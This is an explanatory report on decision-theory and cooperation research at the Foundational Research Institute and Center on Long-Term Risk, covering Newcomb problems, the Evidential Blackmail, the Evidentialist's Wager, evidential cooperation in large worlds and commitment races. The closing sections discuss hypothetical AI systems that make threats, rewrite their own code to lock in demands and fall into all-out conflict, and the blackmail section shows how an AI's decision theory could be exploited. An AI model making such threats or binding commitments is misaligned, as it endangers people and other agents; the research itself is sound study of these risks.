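# Decision theory and cooperation research at the Foundational Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016 to 2024

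## Who did this research, and why did they take evidential decision theory seriously?

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, is a research group that looks for ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Volunteers started it in July 2013. According to CLR's *Transparency* page, it developed as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, and became an independent charity in Britain at the end of 2021. The Swiss foundation stopped operating in 2025.

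The group's main concern is s-risks, or risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page gives reducing involuntary suffering as its main ethical aim and lists cooperation failures between AI systems among its current concerns. Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, bears on both. Powerful agents that can predict one another may trade or make threats, depending partly on how they reason about being predictable. People who mainly want less suffering share the world with people who want other things, so they have reason to ask when compromise serves their goals. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the group's researchers, thought that perhaps the most important practical task was to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory.

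### Two theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that, taken as evidence, makes the highest expected value likely. Both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. They differ over which probability to use:

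- EDT: the probability of the outcome, given that one performs the act.
- CDT: the probability that the act would bring the outcome about.

For most choices the two numbers are the same. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969 and which *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) uses as its starting point. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone.

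Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who follows EDT reasons that if they take one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If they take both, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, so taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Someone who follows CDT reasons that their choice can't change whether the million is there. However likely the million is, the second box adds $1,000, so they should take both.

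Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards two. Oesterheld found the arguments against CDT much stronger than the arguments for it, but he tried to stay neutral about which theory should replace it.

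Problems with boxes and predictors are exotic, but the case that drew the FRI researchers has no predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe two identical programs that play a prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. CDT treats the other program's move as fixed. If that program cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so under CDT both programs defect and get 1 each. But identical programs must make the same move. EDT takes this into account, so under EDT both cooperate. EDT can also favor cooperation when the match is imperfect. If the other player makes the same move 90% of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. Agents whose decisions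 give evidence about one another because they reason in similar ways are called correlated agents, and most of the group's later work on cooperation depends on them.

### The trouble with good news

The standard objection to EDT is that it confuses making things better with getting good news. Philosophers press it with medical Newcomb problems. Oesterheld discusses one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist outside academia. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people prone both to abscesses and to chewing gum. The death rates now look like this:

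| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew gum | 89% | 8% |
| Don't chew | 99% | 11% |

Gum protects everyone, with or without the gene. But chewing is a sign of having the gene, so someone who applies EDT naively would avoid gum even though it would help them.

The first of Oesterheld's two answers is that the correlation in the gum case has a different origin from the correlation between two copies of a program. The gene pushes people towards gum from outside their reasoning, whereas two copies make the same choice because the same reasoning produces both, much as two calculators give the same answer to a sum. Several theories ignore the genetic kind of correlation and still recommend cooperating with a copy, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a variant of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. This answer defends cooperation between similar reasoners, but it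 does little to defend EDT itself, which conditions on every piece of evidence wherever the correlation comes from.

The other answer defends EDT. The people in the first study did not know that gum helps, so the gene presumably worked by giving them a craving. Someone who has read both studies can notice whether she has the craving. Once she knows, her decision gives her no further evidence about her genes, because her calculation already explains the decision. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no sign of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on. In technical terms, knowledge of one's own motives "screens off" the bad news. The defence depends on that self-knowledge. If the gene worked by changing how people calculate, and left no craving to notice, her decision would still be evidence about it.

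In *Exploiting EDT*, Fallenstein (2014) granted that an AI system could defend itself in this way, since it would know its own goals. So she and Nate Soares, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, looked for a case in which self-knowledge would not help. They came up with the Evidential Blackmail, which is easier to follow after a simpler puzzle.

### Acting as one would have committed to act

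In counterfactual mugging, a perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

Before the toss, anyone would want to be committed to paying, because the commitment brings $10,000 half the time and costs $100 half the time, an expected gain of $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. Both CDT and ordinary EDT then advise keeping the money, since paying neither causes the coin to have landed heads nor gives evidence that it did. Oesterheld concludes that one should adopt a general policy of updatelessness, which means acting as one would have committed to act before learning one's present information. An updateless agent still responds to what it learns. It throws away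 a foul-tasting apple, for example, because it would have committed in advance to throwing away foul apples. The policy changes what an agent does only in unusual cases like the coin toss.

Updatelessness is a separate issue from the disagreement between CDT and EDT, and the Evidential Blackmail problem shows why it matters for EDT. An AI system that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks the system for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. The researcher's message explains all of this to the system.

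A system that follows EDT pays, because paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A system that follows CDT refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. The full cost of paying appears only when one compares whole policies. A system disposed to pay gets the message 99.6% of the time and has an expected loss of about $100.2 million, while one disposed to refuse gets it only when there is a scandal and has an expected loss of $0.6 million.

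Abram Demski, commenting on Fallenstein's post, pointed out that a system following EDT would send the researcher's emails to the spam folder if it knew of the scheme beforehand. EDT and common sense therefore agree before the message arrives, but disagree once the system has read it.

Johannes Treutlein, who worked with Oesterheld, gave a reason why an agent might behave updatelessly without having committed to anything. In *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (2017), he argues that someone who predicts you by simulating you must keep the simulation from knowing it is one, or the prediction would be useless. So if you face a predictor, you may be the simulation. You then have to reason from a more impartial standpoint, without knowing whether you are the simulation or the real agent.

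The coin toss is the simplest example. Suppose the predictor simulates you only when the coin lands heads, and shows the simulation tails. If you see tails, you are equally likely to be the real person, who would lose $100 by paying, or the simulation, whose payment would earn the real person $10,000. If you care about the real person's money in either case, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss. CDT also recommends paying, because the simulation's choice causes the real person to receive the $10,000. The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb’s problem* makes the same point about a version of the problem with two transparent boxes.

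In the blackmail case, a simulated system reads the message whether or not there is a scandal, so refusing no longer proves that there is one. Given that the system refuses, its probability of a scandal is 0.4% or 0.8%, depending on how it counts possible copies of itself. Refusing then costs roughly $1 million in expectation and paying roughly $100 million, so even a follower of EDT should refuse. How to count the copies is disputed, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes the confident claim that EDT cannot be combined with anthropic updating. A more basic limit is that the argument requires the predictor to simulate the system. If the predictor analyses the source code instead, there is no simulation that the system could be, and EDT again recommends paying.

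### The Evidentialist's Wager

All this depends on being convinced by EDT, or by something close to it. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021, later argued that even an altruist who thinks CDT much more likely to be correct should still usually act as EDT recommends. MacAskill and Vallinder wrote it with Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman, each of whom had come up with the argument independently.

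Their example uses medicine instead of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor expected you to take B alone, and otherwise none. If the predictor is 99% reliable, then under EDT taking B alone is worth 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. Under CDT, taking both is better by one life.

The paper's first claim is that if you are unsure which theory is right, you should hedge, considering both how likely each theory is to be true and how much is at stake under it. In one supporting case, Box A is empty and Box B may hold $1 million. CDT is indifferent between taking both boxes and taking only B, while EDT strongly favors taking only B. Even someone 90% confident in CDT loses nothing by taking only B, and it seems plain that she should. In another case, a book arrives from the year 10,000 with a conclusive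 proof of the correct theory, at a price of $5. If ten lives are at stake, it would be reckless not to buy it. But if you should simply do what the correct theory recommends, you shouldn't buy it, because both theories recommend acting at once and saving the $5.

Hedging alone does not justify taking only one box when credence in EDT is very low. With 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, the weighted stakes are 0.088 lives against 0.99, which favors taking both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to be more than 11.25 times as large to reverse this.

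Altruism and correlated agents can make up the difference. If many other people face similar choices and reason as you do, your taking one box is evidence that they will too, and that the people who depend on them will get ten doses. An altruist cares about those lives as much as about the ones in front of her. They all count towards the stakes under EDT but not under CDT, because your choice has no effect on what the others do. Even a weak correlation can be enough. Your own decision provides one of the 11.25 units needed, and if it raises each other person's chance of taking one box by 1%, 1,025 such people provide the remaining 10.25. For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

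In an infinite universe, the number of correlated agents is no longer in doubt, but the total benefits of each choice can't be compared, because infinitely many people get doses whichever box you take. "The Evidentialist's Wager" instead compares expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. This rule can rank one world above another even when the same people have the same welfare in both and only their locations differ. The paper therefore claims only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

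A more down-to-earth worry is that some correlations may be harmful. Contrarians might tend to take both boxes when you take one, and other agents might choose as you do but want the opposite, so that their success is your loss. The paper argues that an exact balance between helpful and harmful correlations would be a striking coincidence, and that if the harmful ones dominate, EDT's stakes are still enormous but favour taking both boxes. But EDT uses the agent's own expectations, so the correlations don't need to balance exactly in the world. If the agent has no idea which kind dominates, the effects cancel in expectation and EDT's stakes shrink back to 8.8 lives.

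The wager therefore needs some positive reason to expect more allies than opponents. There are fairly good reasons to expect allies to outnumber contrarians. Oesterheld notes that most of us, on hearing that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, would raise our estimate of how many others do, and evolution is unlikely to favour minds that invert their own conclusions. Also, if each of n agents either cooperates or defects, the average covariance between pairs (a measure of how far their choices move together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n−1)). In a large population, the average can be only slightly negative, because the agents cannot all be opposites of one another.

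None of this addresses agents who reason like you but want the opposite. To discount them, you have to believe that ways of reasoning and values are at least slightly correlated. Each of us has one example, our own reasoning paired with our own values, which is weak evidence for that correlation.

Weighing CDT against EDT requires putting both theories on one scale. This is hard to do with moral theories, since there is no agreed way to convert a broken promise into units of utility. MacAskill and colleagues think it is easier here, because CDT and EDT disagree about probabilities and can share a single measure of how good outcomes are. They answer the objection that this favours EDT with a case in which CDT has more at stake. You and your evil twin face similar boxes, but the sums in his are half of yours, and he gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your charity's work. The stakes are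 $10,000 for CDT and only $4,800 for EDT. The reply is sound, but they think such cases are rare, so it does little to answer anyone who objects to letting a theory with 1% credence settle nearly every altruistic choice.

Hedging also faces a regress, which the paper leaves unresolved. If you should hedge between theories of choice, you should presumably also be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. The authors assume that some solution exists, and say it is still an open question whether one ought to hedge at all.

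A critic could also reject the wager by giving EDT zero credence, since even enormous stakes count for nothing when multiplied by zero. The Evidential Blackmail seems to be a reason to do so. A commenter on *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail problem*, a forum link to Treutlein's post, replies that blackmail is a kind of attack, and that any theory does badly when attackers single out its followers. The reply has some merit, since Soares and Fallenstein describe a different blackmailer, who plants a computer virus and demands money to stop it, and a follower of CDT pays. But that blackmailer can do real damage, whereas the researcher in the Evidential Blackmail has no power over the scandal, and a system that pays gets nothing for its $100 million.

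Isaacs and Levinstein give a case with no predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin, and they will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability on tails and 10% on heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. His captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is sure he would choose the same way each time. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does, the light may be red only because he paid in the first round, so he assigns a lower chance to torture. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the dollar only makes his evidence worse. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the result depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. For those who accept that view, the case is harder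 to dismiss than the blackmail, because nobody in it is trying to exploit John's decision theory.

However, these cases only count against EDT when it is applied after the bad news has come in. An updateless follower of EDT, who chooses a policy before seeing the message or the light, refuses to pay in both cases. The wager also does not depend on EDT alone, since MacAskill and colleagues extend it to functional decision theory, a rival theory in which agents ask what would follow if their decision procedure gave a different output. Its followers refuse the blackmailer, keep John's dollar, and still count the choices of other agents who use the same procedure. There may be far fewer of those agents than of the loosely similar people whom EDT counts, so the figure of 1,025 agents at 1% would have to be recalculated.

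## Can we cooperate with agents we will never meet?

The Evidentialist's Wager gives altruists a reason to care how distant agents who reason like them will choose. Four years before it appeared, Oesterheld had argued that such agents should each put some effort into the others' goals, even if they want different things. They can never meet or exchange messages, but an agent who helps has evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping too, and that some of them are furthering its goals. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

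### The donation game

"Superrationality" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for cooperating because similar reasoners will probably reach the same decision. Oesterheld adapts one of Hofstadter's games. Twenty people who think alike about odd problems each get a letter and must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. A player who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Everyone cares only about their own money.

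If all 20 cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each gets $5. But whatever the others do, you are $5 better off defecting, so CDT recommends it.

EDT treats your choice as evidence about what the others will do. Suppose each of them cooperates with probability p if you cooperate and q if you defect. Cooperating is then worth 38p, and defecting is worth 38q + 5. EDT therefore recommends cooperating if p − q is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

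When Hofstadter tried a game like this on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected. Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because there are few of us, we can reward and punish one another, and we often know too much about what others will do. He imagines a postal worker who reads the players' cards and reliably tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice is then almost no further evidence about theirs, so you lose the superrational reason to cooperate unless you are updateless. We have no such information about the choices of distant civilisations.

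### Many weak correlations

Thirteen points is a lot to expect from agents only loosely similar to you, but Oesterheld answers that there are probably a great many of them. Several theories in physics imply that the universe is far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite. Even if 99.99% of all agents aren't correlated with you at all, a billion others could be. If your cooperating makes each of those one percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

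This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth taking. But the victim of the mugging will almost certainly get nothing, whereas when a billion agents decide more or less independently, small chances add up to a fairly predictable total. Similarly, if each of a million balls in a box has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue ones. This reply works only if the chances are independent. If the universe is small or EDT is wrong, ECL loses all 10 million cooperators at once. To answer those doubts, ECL has to rely on the wager's reasoning that high stakes make up for low credence.

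How much should you give up for the others? Oesterheld works this out for n agents who have unrelated goals and always make the same choice. Each can produce b_u units of value for itself, or b_other units for each of k agents picked at random. If you help yourself, so does everyone, and you get b_u. If you help others, so does everyone, and each of the n agents has a k/n chance of picking you. You can then expect n × (k/n) × b_other, which is k × b_other. So you should help others when

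k × b_other > b_u.

Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it is left. She could add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 to the goals of agents who value art and discovery. Under the rule, she should add the 100, because her own goals get no priority.

The rule no longer depends on the number of agents, which matters when correlations are weak. If your cooperating raises each other agent's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, your return is about 0.01 × k × b_other, however many agents there are. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if k × b_other is more than a hundred times b_u. A large universe makes up for weak correlations only if k grows with it, so that one act can serve a goal that many agents share. Reducing suffering everywhere is plausibly such a goal. But then many agents who share your goal also make decisions correlated with yours,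 so if you cooperate, they are more likely to divert effort from that goal. Oesterheld's calculation leaves out this loss because all of its agents have different goals.

A related objection is that people may be correlated only with near-copies of themselves, who want the same things and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and works with almost any goals. Even pure sadists, playing a donation game in which the payoffs are hours of torture, would do best to cooperate with one another. This reply makes it plausible that agents with different values can be correlated, but it doesn't show that they are correlated as strongly as agents with the same values.

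Contrarians are probably rare, for the same reasons that support the wager. An agent also probably couldn't profit by turning itself into one, so that it defects while everyone else cooperates. If its choices are already correlated with other agents' choices, they will probably try the same trick. If they aren't correlated, the trick gains it nothing over defecting. A cruder version fails in the same way. A player called Dennis would like the rule to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but every other player has the same reason to put in their own name.

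### Help without repayment

Ordinary cooperation relies on people returning favours, but nobody can return one in Oesterheld's donation ladder. Each player on a long list can either give $5 to the next person down or take $2, without knowing their own position. Only the person above you can help you, and they are deciding in the same way as you. Cooperating is worth it if it raises the chance that the person above you cooperates by more than 40 percentage points ($2/$5). The threshold is higher than in the donation game because only one person can benefit you, instead of 19.

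If the players know their positions on the ladder, cooperation breaks down. The first player has nobody above her, so she defects. The second can work this out and defects too, and so on down the ladder. Updateless players cooperate anyway, because they would have committed to it before learning their positions. Oesterheld applies the idea to a powerful civilisation that discovers a primitive one. The powerful civilisation has reason to spare the primitive one, because stronger civilisations that reason the same way would then probably spare the powerful one too.

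Pretending to help achieves nothing, because helping half-heartedly is evidence that agents elsewhere will do the same. Cooperators can leave out agents who don't cooperate in this way at all, because doing so isn't evidence that cooperators will be left out. ECL therefore can't replace morality, since it gives no direct reason to help animals, small children or committed followers of CDT, although many cooperators may care about them anyway.

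### Who gets how much?

In the donation game everyone is in the same position, so the fair terms are obvious. Oesterheld's cake example shows what happens when they aren't. Three players with closely correlated reasoning can send each other cake but can't talk:

- Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much.
- Player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and likes strawberry four times as much.
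- Player 3 has one strawberry cake, and likes both flavours equally.

Oesterheld points out that everyone would gain if player 1 ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla. Everyone would also gain if player 2 got both strawberry cakes, player 1 got two and a half vanilla cakes and player 3 got one and a half. If a cake of the flavour a player likes less counts as 1, the results are:

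| | No trade | First division | Second division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Player 2 prefers the second division, and player 3 prefers the first. If you send player 2 a strawberry cake, you have evidence that you will get something back, but no evidence of how much.

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which measure how well an outcome meets each agent's goals. The weights should be impartial, because agents who favour themselves lose some of the gains from cooperation. Suppose two agents can each take 10 units or give the other 11. If both give, each ends up with 11, but if each puts 20% more weight on its own goals, both take the 10.

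It is less clear what counts as impartial. Scaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up might require a millionaire to spend half her money on a beggar's goals and get little in return. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone the same expected gain. He thinks a promising approach is to scale utility functions to have the same variance, a measure of how widely their values are spread. He also notes that no weights work reliably for the cakes. Maximizing a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to whichever player's weighted liking for it is greatest, and does the same with the vanilla, so at least one of the three players gets nothing unless there is an exact tie.

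### What should cooperators do?

Oesterheld argues that knowing very little about what distant agents want doesn't justify pursuing only our own goals, because we don't know how common our own values are elsewhere either. Whatever you value, other values are about as common on Earth, so you have no reason to assume that yours are typical. He also thinks we can safely make some guesses, for example that few aliens will care about the Bible or the United States, and that many evolved species probably care about satisfying the preferences of others.

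From this he tentatively concludes that people should promote ordinary cooperation on Earth, encourage moral reflection and pluralism, and favour widely shared concerns over tribal ones. People who mainly want less suffering, as many at FRI did, would have to refrain from campaigning to shift concern from happiness or nature to suffering, unless their society cares unusually little about suffering. If they campaign, people elsewhere with the opposite priorities are more likely to campaign too, and the efforts cancel out.

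Oesterheld also gave priority to how AI systems reason about decision theory partly because we know so little about the values of distant agents. A superintelligent system could learn far more about those values than we can, and could work out the compromise itself. Leaving this to the system is safer than programming in our guesses about what aliens want, because a system that discovered there was nobody to cooperate with could stop compromising. Its original goals would still matter, since they help determine the compromise.

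### A bargain with unknown partners

Treutlein tried to make the terms precise in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which he first drafted in 2018. He models ECL as bargaining under incomplete information, in which agents don't know one another's values or circumstances and have only beliefs about how common each kind of agent is. He assumes that the value of what happens in different parts of the universe adds up, which suits someone who wants to maximize total happiness but not someone who cares about the average.

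When there are very many agents, your own actions are a negligible part of the total, so the outcome depends on what everyone else does. A compromise benefits you if the expected gain from agents with different goals is greater than the expected loss from agents who share your goals but now spend some of their effort on other goals.

Oesterheld suspected that agents who maximise differently weighted sums of utility functions miss out on gains that all of them could have had. Treutlein proves a version of this for cases where the possible trade-offs between goals vary smoothly, but he rejects setting the weights by normalising the utility functions. In his counterexample, player 1 can give up 1 unit to bring player 2 a gain of 3. Player 2 has nothing to offer in return, because her favourite action is already the best one for player 1. Both utility functions have the same variance, so maximising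 the normalised sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice. He goes from 0 to −1, so he has no reason to take part. The case is extreme, since no trade is possible, but it shows that equal variance does not guarantee the gains for everyone that Oesterheld wanted.

Treutlein would therefore choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without one. In his example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of utility from every unit that either of them spends on her goals. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns. When either person spends x units on them, Bob gets √(2x) units of utility, and the utility from the two people's spending is added together. Without an agreement, each spends everything on their own goals, so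 Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8.

This solution leaves nobody worse off, and it does not depend on the scale of anyone's utility function. If you multiply Bob's utilities by 100, every product grows a hundredfold, so the same agreement still has the largest product. Agents who can't communicate also need a solution that others are likely to find. Treutlein argues that this one is simple and follows from plausible axioms, so it could be a focal point, an option people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Part of his evidence is that there are many more academic papers on the Nash solution than on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He admits this may partly reflect Nash's fame and the fact that his solution came first.

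It is also unclear what "without agreement" means when nobody negotiates. It could mean that everyone pursues their own goals, or that everyone does whatever would best strengthen their bargaining position, and the two can lead to different bargains. Under either reading, some agents can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

### Beliefs that support cooperation

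In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept in game theory, no player can do better by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Treutlein instead uses Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria. A dependency equilibrium is a set of shared beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated. Any action a player might take must have the highest expected value among their options, where each option's expected value is conditional on taking it.

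In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If both players believe there is a 99% chance that both will cooperate and a 1% chance that both will defect, each can expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. This remains true as the 1% shrinks towards zero, so certain mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The definition uses a shrinking chance because one can't calculate the expected payoff of an action that has no chance of happening.

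Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution therefore qualifies if the outcome without agreement is that everyone pursues their own goals. But mutual defection and many lopsided bargains also qualify. Dependency equilibria show that cooperation is consistent with EDT, but Treutlein has to rely on the focal point to determine which correlations agents should believe in.

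### How quickly do the gains shrink?

One of Treutlein's examples has two sets of goals that are equally common overall. Each agent has one unit of resources to divide between them, and the value it produces for each is the square root of what it spends. But agents may believe that most others share their own goals. With very many agents, the Nash bargaining solution gives these results:

| Chance that another agent has the other goals | Resources each agent gives to the other goals | Gain over no cooperation |
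|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

In the second row, three quarters of the other agents share your goals, so without cooperation you can expect 0.75 per agent. Cooperation raises this to 0.75 × √0.9 + 0.25 × √0.1, or about 0.79. The gains shrink, as Stuart Armstrong had found in earlier work on this kind of trade, because there are fewer agents with other goals to help you, and each of them gives less because it doubts that there are many agents like you. If returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic utilities, the gains are larger and shrink more slowly.

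The same arithmetic applies to the objection about near-copies. An extension of the model excludes agents whose choices are independent of yours and weights the rest by how likely they are to reason as you do. Suppose the two sets of goals are equally common, but agents who share your goals are nine times as likely to reason like you. The other goals then have a weight of only 10%, and you should give them about 1% of your resources. Oesterheld's radical compromise, in which your own goals get no priority, requires correlations to be about as strong between agents with different values as between agents with the same values, and nobody has a good way to measure either correlation.

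CLR's *Overview* of research on ECL lists eight other pieces from 2023. Their topics include whether we can benefit the values of distant AI systems, whether our choices are analogous to theirs, and when EDT recommends looking for evidence about correlations. The list runs to 2025, but CLR no longer counts ECL among its research priorities.

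## Why might rational agents commit too early?

Agents who bargain without talking have many possible agreements to choose from, and each wants the one that favors it most. An agent can try to get its way by committing to a demand before the others make theirs. In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can start a race in which every agent commits too early, sometimes with disastrous results. CLR lists the post among its research, although it only hired Kokotajlo in 2020.

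He traced discussion of the problem back to 2009, and credited Scott Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Abram Demski with already having described a form of it that he considered especially dangerous. The philosopher Derek Parfit had told a similar story in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to make the other work for him. The other frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Then the first man forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut, and both die.

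### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. He describes them as "bullies" because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and as "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more.

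The game of Chicken shows what happens when two of them meet. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep going). A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| A dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose A throws her steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B can now get −1 by swerving or −10 by crashing, so he swerves, and A gets her best result. B could have done the same to her, but if they both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

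An agent commits first, in the sense that matters here, if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if it acts later. Suppose B moves first in a game of Chicken but can predict A perfectly. If A would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares. If she would dare whatever he did, he predicts this and swerves, so she wins despite moving second. An agent can also learn about a rival just by thinking about what it will probably do, so an agent that wants to commit first has a reason to stop thinking early.

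Updatelessness makes this worse, because an agent that becomes updateless in effect makes many commitments at once, one for each situation it might later face. Kokotajlo thinks consequentialist agents have a strong incentive to do this as soon as they can, especially if they bargain by predicting one another's reasoning, because then they can't bluff. Everyone would be better off if they all learned more before committing, but each agent does better by committing a little sooner. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

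Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats and costly fights might be more common among AI systems than among people, where they are fairly rare. An AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, and its victims might find it harder to retaliate. Reputation might also restrain such systems less. A schoolchild can refuse to hand over her lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying, but a single threat could be terrible enough to outweigh that concern. Kokotajlo does not claim that disaster is the most likely outcome, and he grants that bargaining may matter little on Earth if one system becomes far stronger than everyone else.

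### Two ideas of fairness

Early commitments can cause a disaster even if neither side wants to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which keeps the parties' gains in proportion to the best result each could get. When they meet many years later, neither can back down, and the result is all-out war.

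Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how the two standards can give different results. A and B can divide 20 units of a resource. A can use all 20, while B can use at most 10. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

- Under the Nash solution, each gets 10. The product of their gains is 100, and no other division gives a larger one.
- Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 13.3 and B gets 6.7. A's best possible result is 20 and B's is 10, so A must get twice as much as B.

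If A has locked in a demand for 13.3 units and B has locked in a demand for 10, their demands total 23.3, which exceeds the 20 available, so both get nothing. Each believes it asked only for its fair share. If they had held each other's standards of fairness, A would have asked for 10 and B for 6.7, leaving 3.3 units unclaimed. The demands conflict because each agent holds the standard that favours it, which is likely to happen often if agents choose their standards with their own interests in mind.

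### Refusing to reward commitments

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races only happen between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose you and a stranger can split $10 if you agree on how, and you think $5 each is fair. The stranger has bound himself to accept no less than $6. In your place, Yudkowsky would accept the remaining $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The stranger can then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), so his demand gains him nothing, however early he committed to it.

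Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably do something like this. But they would not be consequentialists in his sense, because an agent that looked only at consequences would take the remaining $4. He was less sure that the AI systems people actually build would do the same. The accounts of rationality that experts would offer, including CDT, EDT and ordinary game theory, are all consequentialist in this sense, and a system might already be in a race by the time it could improve on them. Wei Dai doubted that the problem has a good solution even in theory. He had thought about it on and off since 2009, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory of choice.

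Anthony DiGiovanni argued in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), which CLR also lists among its research, that a further difficulty remains even if everyone is highly capable. Refusing unfair demands deters a rival who is still deciding how much to demand and will take your policy into account. But you chose your policy without taking the rival's into account, to avoid being exploited. The rival may have done the same, in which case your policy won't deter them.

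B thinks A's fair share is 10. If A demands 13.3, B would follow Yudkowsky and accept with a probability just under 10/13.3, or 75%. They would then both get nothing about a quarter of the time, even though A was never trying to take advantage of B. This is far better than certain conflict, but it leaves a large risk if the stakes are high.

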